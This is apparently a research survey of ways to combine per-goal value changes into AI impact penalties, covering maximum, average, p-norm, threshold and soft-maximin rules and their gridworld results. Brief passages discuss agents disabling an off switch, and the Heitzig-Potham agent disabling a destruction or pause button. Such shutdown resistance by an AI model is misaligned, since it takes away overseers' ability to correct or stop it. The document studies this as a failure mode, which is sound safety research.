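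Maximin and minimax regret can favour different options. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) gives an example with two possible situations, where the best available results are 4 in the first and 9 in the second. The options include A, which is worth 4 in both situations, and B, which is worth 2 in the first and 7 in the second. Maximin favours A because it guarantees 4. Minimax regret favours B because it falls short of the best result by only 2 in each situation, while A falls short by 5 in the second.

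Taking the maximum over value differences is closer to minimax regret than to maximin, because value differences and regret both measure a shortfall from some reference. If the agent can't achieve a goal whatever it does, that goal's regret and value difference are both 0. Under maximin, the same goal could determine the worst case for every policy and leave the agent with no reason to protect anything else. Regan and Boutilier also describe maximin as the more conservative rule. Their guarantee for minimax regret, which resembles the one above, is that if the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ under any reward function in the set.

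However, regret compares a policy with the best one for each reward function, while an impact penalty compares the agent's effect with a baseline such as doing nothing. Doing nothing therefore has a penalty of 0 but may have a very large regret.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which has an agent plan for the worst-case reward function, shows why a reference point matters. Unlike planning for the expected reward, planning for the worst case can lead to different behaviour depending on how the features are encoded. For example, adding 100 to every value under one candidate reward function could stop that function from ever being the worst. The paper therefore considers measuring reward relative to the initial state, to typical features of the training environment or to the expected reward across trajectories. An impact penalty already uses its baseline as a reference point, so a constant added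 to both the actual and baseline values cancels out in the difference.

Guarding against every possibility with one policy can also reduce performance. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) instead allows k policies, each of which has to cover only part of the set of possible decision processes. It proves that dividing the set optimally into k groups and using a minimax-regret policy for each gives the best possible set of k policies.

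Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use minimax regret to choose which questions to ask the user about side effects. They describe the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The user has told the agent that it may change some features and must not change others. The agent doesn't know whether it may change the rest, and it treats changing them as forbidden until the user permits it.

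In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving one of two boxes, which may contain something fragile, or walking around the boxes and opening a door. The robot may ask the user one question about at most k features. For each possible question, it calculates how much worse its plan could be than if it had asked a different one, taking the worst case over what the user would allow. It asks the question with the smallest worst-case loss.

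The regret here measures lost task reward, not damage. Protection against damage comes from the ban on changing unknown features. This ban resembles a maximum with no tolerance, since a single violation rules out a plan, however little else the plan changes. Krakovna and colleagues object that such constraints are too inflexible, because a ban on making the starting state unreachable would prevent an agent from making an omelette, whatever the reward. The agent can avoid this problem by asking the user, provided that the user can answer and the agent's description of the world already includes the relevant features.

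Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 by 6 grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method grew when the agent had many relevant features to choose from. A follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the agent has no plan it knows to be safe. The agent then asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

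### Two maxima in an early proposal

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposed two penalties that use a maximum, before relative reachability and AUP existed. Both compare the world where an AI system has been turned on with the world where it never was.

The designer describes the world with millions or billions of diverse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values for all of these variables belong to the same cell. The penalty is the largest difference, across all cells, between a cell's probability if the system is on and its probability if the system is off. Armstrong and Levinstein picture the system manoeuvring inside a box with a great many dimensions. Each added variable should make a harmful loophole harder to find, since the system has to satisfy all the constraints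 at once.

Penalising only the largest change in any cell's probability can miss a large effect spread over many outcomes. Suppose the world would end up in one of 1,000 equally likely cells without the system, and in one of 1,000 entirely different, equally likely cells with it. The system is then certain to change the outcome, but no cell's probability changes by more than 0.001. The sum of the absolute changes would be 2, the highest possible. The maximum would still detect a system that forces the world into one particular cell, because that cell's probability would rise to nearly 1.

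The second penalty is closer to AUP. The designer collects a large set of utility functions and takes the largest absolute change in expected utility that comes from learning that the system is on, across all these functions and across sets of other facts an observer might know. Armstrong and Levinstein want the set of utility functions to include something close to everything people care about, along with others in case the designer has overlooked a vulnerability. The guarantee for the true goal depends on this same condition. But their penalty concerns the world's expected utility, while AUP concerns what the agent could attain if it pursued each goal.

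### Rewards based on what others can achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, compare average-case and worst-case rules in a different setting. One agent completes its task, and then other agents act in the world it leaves behind. The first agent has a list of possible value functions V for these others, with a probability P(V) for each. When it finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward based on their prospects, which can take four forms:

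- The expected-value reward is Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average value of the final state to others.
- The worst-case reward is the smallest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
- The worst-off-agent reward first averages over the possible value functions of each agent and then takes the smallest of these averages.
- The negative-change reward is Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state.

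None of the four rewards is a maximum of value differences, and only the negative-change reward compares the result with a baseline. Its capped values have the same form as the future-tasks reward, so the agent gains nothing by making others better off than they were at the start. The other three favour high future value whatever the starting point, so they encourage the agent to help as well as to avoid harm.

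The worst-case and worst-off-agent rewards differ when the agent is unsure what somebody wants. Suppose the final state is worth either 0 or 10 to one person, with equal probability, and exactly 4 to another. The worst-case reward is 0, but the worst-off-agent reward is 4, because the first person's average of 5 is higher than the second person's 4. Focusing on the worst-off comes from a social welfare measure associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

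"Caring coefficients" determine how much these extra rewards count relative to the agent's own task. In the worst-off-agent formula, each agent's coefficient multiplies its average before the designer takes the minimum. Awkwardly, a higher coefficient makes an agent more likely to determine the result when the values are negative, as for agents that lose 1 at every step, but less likely when they are positive. With averages of 5 and 4, doubling the second agent's coefficient turns its 4 into an 8, so the first agent's 5 becomes the minimum.

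The rules lead to different behaviour in the doll example, where several agents want to play with a doll and lose 1 for every step they take. The first agent plays with it and then decides where to leave it. Under the expected-value reward, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case reward, it minimises the distance to the furthest agent. Under the negative-change reward, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off. The example doesn't include the worst-off-agent reward.

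A corridor with invented numbers makes the arithmetic visible. Five others start at squares 0, 1, 2, 3 and 12, and the doll is at square 9. Ignoring the cost of carrying it, the relevant placements are:

| Doll left at | Average distance | Largest distance | Largest increase in anyone's distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square 2 | 2.8 | 10 | 7 |
| Square 6 | 4.8 | 6 | 3 |
| Square 9 | 6.6 | 9 | 0 |

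The expected-value reward favours square 2, the worst-case reward square 6 and the negative-change reward square 9. A penalty on the largest loss relative to the initial state also favours square 9, so it differs from the worst-case reward even though both depend on a single extreme number. Moving the doll to square 6 helps the people who were worst placed but makes the person at square 12 walk three squares further.

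Protecting one party from a large loss may impose small losses on everybody else. In another example from the paper, a neighbour loses 20 whenever somebody walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest path to an exit. With a coefficient of 1 for the neighbour, the first agent takes a longer path. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 building a fence, and a third agent then has to take the longer path too. The example uses a weighted sum, so a large enough coefficient can give one goal much of the protection that a maximum would, provided the designer knows in advance which goal needs it.

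Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may have very different scales. Correcting for scale matters even more under a maximum or minimum than under a sum, because a single goal measured in large units can determine the result by itself. They also leave open where a realistic list of value functions would come from.

### Saturation

A worst-case rule can't distinguish between harming one party and harming several equally badly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a mail room whose key can be left in three places. Two of five other agents can get into the first place, four into the second and all five into the third. When the reward of the agent leaving the key depends on the share of the others who can still use it, the agent chooses the first place with a caring coefficient of 1, the second with 5 and the third with 25. If the reward depended only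 on the worst-off agent, the first two places would be equally bad, because at least one agent is locked out of each.

For an impact penalty, this leads to saturation. Take relative reachability, but with the largest loss in place of the average:

max_y max( R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0 )

One of the states y is the baseline state itself. Since R(baseline; baseline) = 1, the loss for that state is 1 − R(current; baseline). The largest loss can't be smaller than any single loss, so

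largest loss ≥ 1 − R(current; baseline)

The right-hand side is the unreachability measure, which penalises how hard it is to return to a single reference state, the baseline. If the agent can no longer return to the baseline, R(current; baseline) is 0 and the penalty reaches its maximum of 1.

The two measures are equal, so taking the maximum over all states turns relative reachability back into the measure that Krakovna and colleagues designed it to replace. To reach any state y, the agent could first go to the baseline state and then continue to y, so R(current; y) is at least R(current; baseline) × R(baseline; y). The loss for y is therefore at most R(baseline; y) × (1 − R(current; baseline)), which can't exceed 1 − R(current; baseline).

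In the world with two vases, breaking the second vase raises the average penalty from 0.475 to 0.7, but the maximum is already 1 after the first break.

### The Box level

Krakovna and colleagues tested unreachability in a gridworld called Box, where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, from which nothing can retrieve it. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every move.

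Neither push can be undone exactly. After pushing the box right and then back, the agent is on the other side of it, so the original arrangement of agent and box cannot be reached. Both pushes therefore have an unreachability of 1, and the agent has no reason to take the longer path. An average would give a higher penalty for pushing the box into the corner than for pushing it right, because the corner push makes many more states unreachable.

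The results match this reasoning. Under all three baselines, agents with an unreachability penalty had a scaled performance of 0, the same as agents with no penalty. Agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty, both of which use averages, scored close to 1 under all three.

Because unreachability equals relative reachability with a maximum, the same experiments also provide a comparison between a maximum and an average. With truncated differences, no discounting and the inaction baseline, the results in the four levels were:

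| Combining rule | Sushi | Vase | Survival | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum (unreachability) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Average (relative reachability) | pass | pass | fail | pass |

With discounting, both rules fail Vase and the other results stay the same.

In Survival, a loss-only penalty protected the off switch when it used the maximum, which complicates the case for absolute differences. This is probably because the baseline is a state in which the agent has been shut down, and an agent that has disabled the switch can no longer reach that state. The maximum counts this as a total loss, while the average spreads it over every state. The protection depends on treating "being shut down" as one of the goals, and it would also apply to any other act that made the baseline state unreachable.

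An agent can pass a test because its penalty is saturated and has no effect on its behaviour. In the Sushi level with the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability penalty made the agent take the sushi off the belt, but the unreachability penalty didn't. The starting state soon becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the unreachability penalty stays at 1 for every action. The agent then behaves as if it had no penalty, which happens to be harmless in this level.

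### Damage that costs nothing extra

Saturation is most serious when a task requires an irreversible action. An agent that has broken eggs for an omelette can't return to a state with those eggs intact. If the list contains every state as a goal, the maximum is already 1, and under the inaction baseline the agent can break every vase in the kitchen without adding to its penalty. Raising λ may stop the agent from making the omelette, but it can't make the agent more careful while cooking.

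The same problem arises before any goal has been destroyed. If a task unavoidably lowers one of ten goals by 5, the agent can lower each of the other nine by up to 5 without increasing the penalty. Penalising the maximum still guarantees that the true goal loses at most 5, but it gives the agent no reason to do better on the other goals.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent incurs a new penalty each time it does damage. The penalties total 100 if it destroys ten goals worth 10 each in ten separate steps, but only 10 if it destroys all ten at once. As with division by SCALE, the agent is better off doing all the damage in a single action.

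Ignoring the smaller losses can also reverse a sensible ranking. Suppose a fifth action lowers all ten goals from 10 to 1. Its largest difference is 9, so the maximum penalises it slightly less than action A, which destroys one goal and leaves the other nine untouched. A designer who thinks each goal is equally likely to be the true goal would expect to lose 9 from the fifth action and only 1 from A.

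### Errors in the estimated values

Outside very small worlds, an agent has to learn attainable values, and its estimates contain errors. Suppose an action has no real effect on any goal, but each estimated value difference has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected largest error is about 1.5σ for 10 goals, 2σ for 30 and 3.2σ for 1,000. With absolute differences, errors in both directions count, and the figures for 10 and 1,000 goals rise to about 1.9σ and 3.4σ. Under the AUP formula, doing nothing still has a penalty of exactly 0, because the agent subtracts an estimate from itself. Every harmless action therefore looks worse than doing nothing, and the gap grows with the number of goals.

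Averaging works better here. With truncated differences, errors add about 0.4σ to the average penalty for a harmless action, however many goals there are, and this amount varies less between actions as the list grows. Turner uses the average to estimate the expected change, and a longer list also brings it closer to that value. Adding a goal can only raise the maximum or leave it the same, so the maximum settles only if it reaches the largest change that any goal in the distribution could produce.

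The maximum is nevertheless much better at detecting a single large loss among many goals. With 1,000 goals and σ = 1, destroying a goal worth 10 raises the maximum from about 3.2 to about 10. It raises the average by about 0.01, which is less than the typical random variation of 0.018 between actions. Both rules would usually miss a real loss of 2 to one goal.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that none is extreme. If the agent learns all the values with one neural network, many of the errors will probably move together, and the largest will grow more slowly as the list gets longer. However, a training failure that leaves one estimate out of 1,000 wrong by 50 adds 0.05 to an average but can set the maximum at 50. Errors are also likely to be larger in situations the agent has rarely visited, so a maximum tends to penalise unfamiliar actions most. This caution may be useful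 when the familiar options are safe, but it can also keep an agent from trying a safer alternative.

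## Rules between the average and the maximum

An average may barely change when one goal among a thousand is lost, while a maximum gives the agent no reason to limit any loss except the largest. Several families of rules lie between these extremes, and each has a setting for how much weight to give the worst-affected goals. In the formulas below, cᵢ is f(dᵢ), the nonnegative number that the summary function gives for goal i, and n is the number of goals.

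### Powers and roots

A p-norm raises each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root:

penalty = (c₁ᵖ + c₂ᵖ + … + cₙᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the penalty is the plain sum. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the baseline and the current situation, treating each goal's value as a coordinate. As p rises, the largest change makes up more of the total, and in the limit the penalty equals the maximum. The table also includes action E, which lowers all ten goals from 10 to 1.

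| Action | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: destroys one goal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: costs every goal a little | 10 | 3.16 | 1.78 | 1 |
| E: nearly destroys all ten | 90 | 28.5 | 16 | 9 |

A designer who prefers an average can divide the sum of powers by n before taking the root. Action B then has a penalty of 1 at every exponent, while A's penalty rises from 1 to 10 as the exponent increases. The division doesn't change the ratio between the two penalties, so for a fixed list of goals the two versions differ only in the λ they need.

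One loss of size L outweighs n losses of size ℓ if L is greater than ℓ·n^(1/p), which means

p > ln n / ln(L/ℓ)

With 1,000 goals and a loss ten times the size of the small ones, p has to be above 3. If γ is 0.996, a one-step delay reduces a goal's value by only 1/250, and p = 1.3 is enough. A moderate exponent can therefore counteract much of the dilution from a long list of goals.

If p is below about 22, the p-norm also avoids the maximum's odd ranking of E over A. A finite p reduces saturation but doesn't remove it, since destroying a second goal adds 4.1 to the penalty at p = 2 and 1.9 at p = 4. The guarantee for the true goal still holds, because a p-norm is never smaller than its largest term. If the true goal is on the list, its loss can't exceed the penalty.

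### The worst k goals

A designer can instead average only the k largest changes. This gives the maximum when k = 1 and the ordinary average when k = n. For k = 3, action A has a penalty of 10/3 ≈ 3.3 and B has a penalty of 1. Adding goals to the list doesn't dilute the loss if k stays at 3, but it does if k is a fixed share of the list.

The closest relative in the literature is conditional value at risk, a measure of risk in finance and reinforcement learning. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

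CVaR_α(Z) = the expected value of Z, given that Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)

Z is the agent's random future return, and VaR_α(Z) is the level that marks off the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.05, the agent's objective is its average return in the worst 5 per cent of cases. If a designer thinks each of the n auxiliary goals is equally likely to be the true one, averaging the worst k losses is the same calculation with α = k/n, applied to uncertainty about the goal instead of events. This extension is not in the paper. Vamplew and colleagues also suggest learning behaviours for many values of α at once and letting a person choose among them, which would be just as useful for choosing k or p.

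Averaging several goals makes the penalty less sensitive to one bad estimate. The training failure that could set the maximum at 50 adds only about 5 to the average of the ten worst. But the guarantee is weaker, because a true goal on the list can lose up to k times the penalty.

### An exponential soft maximum

Exponentials give another gradual route from the average to the maximum:

penalty = (1/t) · ln( (e^(t·c₁) + … + e^(t·cₙ)) / n )

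The setting t controls how much weight the largest change gets. The penalty is close to the average when t is near 0 and close to the maximum when t is very large. Action B has a penalty of 1 at every t, because all its changes equal 1. Action A's penalty rises from 1.6 at t = 0.1 to 5.5 at t = 0.5 and 7.7 at t = 1.

The right value of t depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, a p-norm also becomes 100 times larger, and a smaller λ restores the old behaviour. With the exponential rule, the same change turns a mild setting into something close to a pure maximum, and reducing λ alone can't correct that. The designer also has to divide t by 100.

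### Ignoring small changes

A threshold τ exempts small changes altogether:

penalty = Σᵢ max(cᵢ − τ, 0)

With τ = 1, B has a penalty of 0 and A has a penalty of 9. A stricter variant counts the whole change once it exceeds the threshold, so A's penalty is 10. Under this variant, the penalty jumps at the threshold. Lowering each of the ten goals by exactly 1 gives a penalty of 0, but lowering each by 1.01 gives a penalty of 10.1.

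Thresholds are useful when estimates are noisy. Suppose, as before, that 1,000 estimated differences have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty counts only losses. With τ = 3, a harmless action has an average penalty of about 0.4, and destroying a goal worth 10 adds about 7. In a plain sum, destroying that goal adds 10, but random errors alone make the sum vary by about 18 from one action to the next.

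The agent can reduce the value of every goal by up to τ without penalty. With 1,000 goals and τ = 1, it could remove a total of 1,000 units of value, and more if it can split a larger loss into steps. A goal worth less than τ has no protection. Setting each threshold as a percentage of that goal's baseline value would protect these goals, but could make the penalty oversensitive to goals that start near zero.

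### Curving each change or the total

The p-norm and the threshold treat each goal separately before adding. Suppose a designer squares losses so that large ones count disproportionately. Squaring each change and then adding gives 100 for A and 10 for B. Adding first and then squaring gives 100 for both, because both totals are 10. No function of the total can distinguish two actions whose totals are equal.

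Applying a curve to the total changes how a large total compares with a small one, and therefore how the penalty trades off against task reward. The root in the p-norm is one such curve. At p = 2, the penalty for A is ten times the penalty for B without the root and 3.16 times with it, but the ranking is the same.

A designer can also apply a curved function to the attainable values themselves and penalise the fall in the result. If the function is ln(V + 1), reducing one goal's value from 10 to 0 gives a penalty of ln 11 ≈ 2.4, while lowering ten goals from 10 to 9 gives a total penalty of 0.95. A fall from 2 to 1 gives 0.41 and a fall from 10 to 9 gives 0.10, so the same loss is penalised more when a goal has little value left. The penalties considered so far depend only on the size of a change and would be equal for those two falls. Published work on soft maxima mostly applies curved functions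 to levels of value, often without a baseline.

### A threshold with a strict order of priority

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, penalise change but keep impact and task reward as separate quantities, with no exchange rate between them. They derive the impact score from what the agent observes of its environment. The score is potential-based, meaning that the agent's reward at each step depends on the change in some measure of how disturbed the world is. The agent loses reward when it disturbs the original order and regains the same amount when it restores it.

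They test several ways of choosing actions by lexicographic ordering, in which a second criterion matters only if the first produces a tie. In the version that later work uses for comparison, the agent chooses an action in two stages:

first maximise min(Q_impact, T), then maximise Q_task

Q_impact is the long-run impact score the agent expects, Q_task is the long-run task reward it expects, and T is the threshold. If T is −0.5, two actions with impact scores of −0.1 and −0.3 both meet it, so the agent takes the one with the higher task reward. Actions with scores of −0.6 and −0.7 both miss it, so the agent takes the first, even if the second has a thousand times the task reward.

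Because the order is strict, when two actions fall just short of the threshold, a tiny error in the estimated impact can decide between them before the task reward is considered. Vamplew and colleagues found that noisy estimates interact badly with nonlinear action selection, which they say nobody had reported before.

Agents may also be unable to learn such orderings reliably. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal. But Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that a family of algorithms converges to the right behaviour. Their agents maximise the first reward fully before considering the second, rather than only up to a threshold, which may explain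 the disagreement.

### Soft maximin

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, partly because a designer may not know where to put a threshold and partly to avoid the paralysis of stricter rules. An earlier workshop version, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), argues that with dozens of objectives, an agent following a strict maximin rule would usually do nothing, because almost any action is bad for at least one objective.

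They apply a curve to the expected value X of each objective and add up the results. Their most successful curve, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), is

f(X) = ln(X + 1) if X is above 0, and 1 − e^(−X) otherwise

The curve rises slowly above zero and falls exponentially below it, so the worst objective dominates the sum. A second curve, SEBA, leaves the task reward unchanged and replaces an impact score X with −X².

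These functions score the level of each objective, and they penalise impact only because one of the objectives is an impact score. If a designer applied SFELLA to the ten value differences, with losses as negative numbers, A would score about −22,025 and B about −17. A gain of 10 would add only 2.4 to the score, so it could offset very little damage.

Smith and colleagues compared the curves with the threshold ordering in four gridworlds from Vamplew's team. In BreakableBottles, the agent delivers two bottles and can carry both at once, but then has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each square between the source and the destination. In UnbreakableBottles, it can pick up a dropped bottle. In Doors, the shortest route leads through doors that the agent should close behind it. In Sokoban, as in the Box level, the shortest route pushes a box irreversibly into a corner. Smith and colleagues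 trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated every test 100 times. The scores below include penalties for side effects that the agent doesn't observe.

| Level | Plain sum, after learning | SFELLA, after learning | Threshold ordering, after learning | SFELLA, during learning | Threshold ordering, during learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BreakableBottles | 27.4 | 36 | 36 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
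| UnbreakableBottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Doors | 25 | 43 | 43 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Sokoban | −4 | 4.4 | 40 | −10.3 | 10.8 |

In three levels, SFELLA ends up performing as well as the threshold ordering and makes fewer mistakes while learning. Its advantage is largest in BreakableBottles. There, an agent that has picked up two bottles can't put one down, and while it is still exploring at random, every way of finishing is too likely to break a bottle. The threshold ordering then gives it no reason to finish. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, so the agent continues. In Sokoban, however, SFELLA usually fails and the threshold ordering succeeds.

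In the Doors level, the agent gets a task reward of 45 and an impact score of −1 if it leaves the doors open, and a reward of 43 and an impact score of 0 if it closes them. A plain sum favours leaving them open, by 44 to 43. Under SFELLA, leaving them open scores ln 46 + 1 − e ≈ 2.1 and closing them scores ln 44 ≈ 3.8, so the agent closes them. The exponential raises the impact penalty from 1 to 1.7, but the logarithm has a larger effect because it shrinks the extra reward for leaving the doors open from 2 to 0.04. Under SEBA, the agent leaves the doors open, because squaring an impact of −1 keeps the penalty at 1.

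A more basic problem with SEBA is that it relies on impact scores never being positive, but the potential-based score is positive when the agent repairs a disturbance. Squaring removes the sign, so SEBA penalises an expected repair as much as damage of the same size. Before choosing a curve, a designer therefore has to know whether a score measures the present disturbance or the latest change in it.

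The team also changed the units of each objective. Multiplying the task reward by anything from 0.01 to 100 left the final results of the threshold ordering almost unchanged, because it never trades task reward off against impact. But when they divided the impact score by 10 and left the threshold unchanged, the agent left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner. SFELLA still closed the doors at that scale but did badly in BreakableBottles. When they multiplied the impact score by 10, SFELLA solved Sokoban with the full score of 40, so its failure there at the original scale was at least partly due to the units.

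Another experiment supports using a smooth curve rather than a stepped one. The team rounded the impact values before applying SFELLA, which removed small differences. In BreakableBottles, the score during learning fell from 6.6 with very fine rounding to 1.4 with very coarse rounding, slightly below the threshold ordering's score. A penalty that exempts small changes may likewise give an agent too little information to learn from.

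All four levels have one task reward and one impact score, so the results concern the trade-off between a task and its side effects, not how a rule weighs many auxiliary goals against one another. The curves also act on long-run expected values. Vamplew and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that values transformed this way no longer add up step by step, so an agent may need to remember its past rewards to choose well. An impact penalty avoids this complication if the designer applies the curve at each step and adds the result to the reward.

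### Rewarding human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine many goals and many people in one formula. Their agent has no task of its own and earns reward according to how much the people around it can achieve. For each person h, V_h(g) is the probability that h would reach a possible goal g, given what h knows and how h is likely to act. The formula first combines the goals of one person and then combines the people:

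X_h = Σ_g V_h(g)^ζ

reward = −( Σ_h X_h^(−ξ) )^η

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, ξ to 1 and η to 1.1 in their experiment. If a person can reach k goals with certainty, X_h is k, so X_h acts as an effective number of options. If we leave out η for simplicity, each person adds −1/X_h to the reward. Reducing one person from two options to one therefore lowers the reward by 0.5. Giving more options to someone who already has two or more cannot make up for this, because even infinitely many options would add at most 0.5. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's "last binary choice".

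The rule penalises a loss concentrated on one person much more than the same total loss spread across several people. Suppose ten people have ten options each. Taking nine options from one person lowers the reward by 0.9, while taking one option from each of nine people lowers it by 0.1.

Within one person's list of goals, the preference is reversed, and a spread-out loss counts for more than a concentrated loss of the same total probability. If somebody can reach ten goals with certainty, losing one entirely reduces X_h from 10 to 9, while reducing all ten probabilities to 0.9 reduces it to 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Heitzig and Potham want the agent to value reliability, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. For a designer worried about action A, squaring the probabilities has the opposite of the desired effect.

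The exponent η curves the total after it has been computed, so it can't change which of two distributions of power at the same moment has the higher reward. Its purpose is to discourage the agent from sacrificing people's power at one time to increase it at another. This is a legitimate use for a curve on the total, because the curve affects trade-offs between moments.

The formula rewards the level of people's power, with no baseline, so the agent has a reason to increase that power as well as preserve it. Unlike a penalty on the agent's own abilities, the formula also measures what people can do. But it doesn't guarantee that people can switch the agent off. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to keep a pause button working in most cases. They also expect it to disable a button that would destroy it, unless people are very unlikely to press that button. An agent that considers itself very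 useful to people might disable the pause button too.

In the experiment, a robot shared a small gridworld with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because there was only one person, the experiment couldn't test the protection against concentrated losses.

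### How much more a catastrophe should cost

To compare these rules, a designer needs to know how large the gap between acceptable and catastrophic plans must be. Turner gives a standard for his proposal to gradually allow more impact, which here means lowering λ from a very high value. A catastrophic plan could become optimal before the designer stops, so Turner wants a buffer between the λ at which an acceptable plan becomes optimal and the λ at which a catastrophic one could.

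He scales task reward so that every plan scores between 0 and 1. A buffer of size α means that λ can fall by a further factor of 1 + α before a catastrophe can become optimal. A sufficient condition is

(penalty of the mildest catastrophe) / (penalty of the costliest acceptable plan) ≥ (1 + α) / (score of the best acceptable plan − score of the worst)

Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the penalty of any acceptable plan, and the best acceptable plan scores 0.3 more than the worst. If acceptable plans have a penalty of at most 1, the best of them beats every unacceptably poor plan once λ is below 0.3. A catastrophe has a penalty of at least 10 and can score at most 1 more than doing nothing, so it can't be optimal until λ falls to 0.1. The designer therefore has a margin of a factor of 3 (α = 2). If the worst acceptable plan scores 0.4, a catastrophe can score at most 0.6 more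 than that plan and has at least 9 more penalty, which raises the margin to a factor of 4.5.

The condition protects the designer only if the first λ is already safe and the steps are small. It also depends on the catastrophe that the rule penalizes least, so it fails if the rule penalizes even one catastrophe too lightly.

Each action can stand for a whole plan. The first two columns below show the penalty for a catastrophe divided by the penalty for B, the acceptable plan. In the last column, A is the acceptable plan (for example, making an omelette, which uses up some eggs) and E is the catastrophe.

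| Rule | Concentrated catastrophe (A/B) | Spread catastrophe (E/B) | Spread catastrophe, concentrated acceptable loss (E/A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum or average | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| p-norm, p = 2 | 3.2 | 9 | 2.8 |
| p-norm, p = 4 | 5.6 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Average of the worst three | 3.3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Exponential soft maximum, t = 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Maximum | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Sum of squares, no root | 10 | 81 | 8.1 |
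| Square of the sum | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Sum above a threshold of 0.9 | 9.1 | 81 | 8.9 |

Moving from the sum towards the maximum widens the gap for a concentrated catastrophe, but narrows it by the same factor if the task itself requires a concentrated loss. Squaring the total helps only against catastrophes whose losses are spread out. The sum of squares and the threshold do well in all three columns because they penalize large losses disproportionately and still add them up.

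The advantage of these rules depends on the number of goals. With 1,000 goals, the sum of squares penalizes a one-step delay to all of them ten times as much as destroying one, and a threshold of 0.9 penalizes it about eleven times as much. A threshold of 1 would still give the delay no penalty, so the threshold has to be at least as large as the deviation that ordinary work causes, which a designer may not know in advance.

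These rules treat all goals alike, so at every setting they give making an omelette the same penalty as a catastrophe that destroys one equally valuable goal. Only weights or a different list of goals can separate the two acts.

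## Averaging before or after the differences are measured

The rules compared so far start from one value difference per goal. To get that number, the agent usually averages over the possible outcomes of its action, and sometimes over future time as well. A designer may also average over the goals before applying f. The order matters because an average can combine losses with gains, or a rare disaster with a likely success, and no function applied afterward can separate them.

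Both standard summary functions satisfy the same inequality:

f(average of the differences) ≤ average of f(each difference)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any function whose graph is straight or bends upwards. For the truncated and absolute differences, the two sides are equal if no two differences have opposite signs. If some are losses and others are gains, averaging first gives a lower penalty.

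### Netting across goals

Action D delays five goals and improves five, so adding up its value differences before applying f gives 5 − 5 = 0. The penalty is then 0 under either f, instead of 10 with absolute differences and 5 with truncated ones. The order doesn't affect the penalties for actions A, B and C, because none of them causes both losses and gains. Large changes can also cancel, so an action that destroyed five goals and doubled the value of the other five would have a penalty of 0 if its differences were added first, although its absolute differences add up to 100.

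A penalty on the change in an agent's power also lets gains and losses cancel in this way. Power is, roughly, the average attainable value over a distribution of goals. In his doctoral thesis, Turner proves that the change in power is a lower bound on the average absolute change. The two are equal when the values for all goals move in the same direction. Preventing a shutdown raises all ten values from 0 to 10, so both measures equal 10, and a penalty on power protects the off switch as well as an averaged absolute difference does. But action D leaves power at 10, and the agent could keep trading some goals for others without penalty.

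Netting also undermines a guarantee in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The post proves that if the auxiliary goals include every goal a computer could evaluate, an action that changes the attainable value of the agent's own goal must also change the attainable value of at least one other goal, so the agent can't make progress without making some term in the penalty positive. This conclusion depends on taking the absolute value of each goal's change separately, since a loss on one goal could otherwise cancel a gain on another. The theorem also requires the complete set of goals, which no designer can use in practice.

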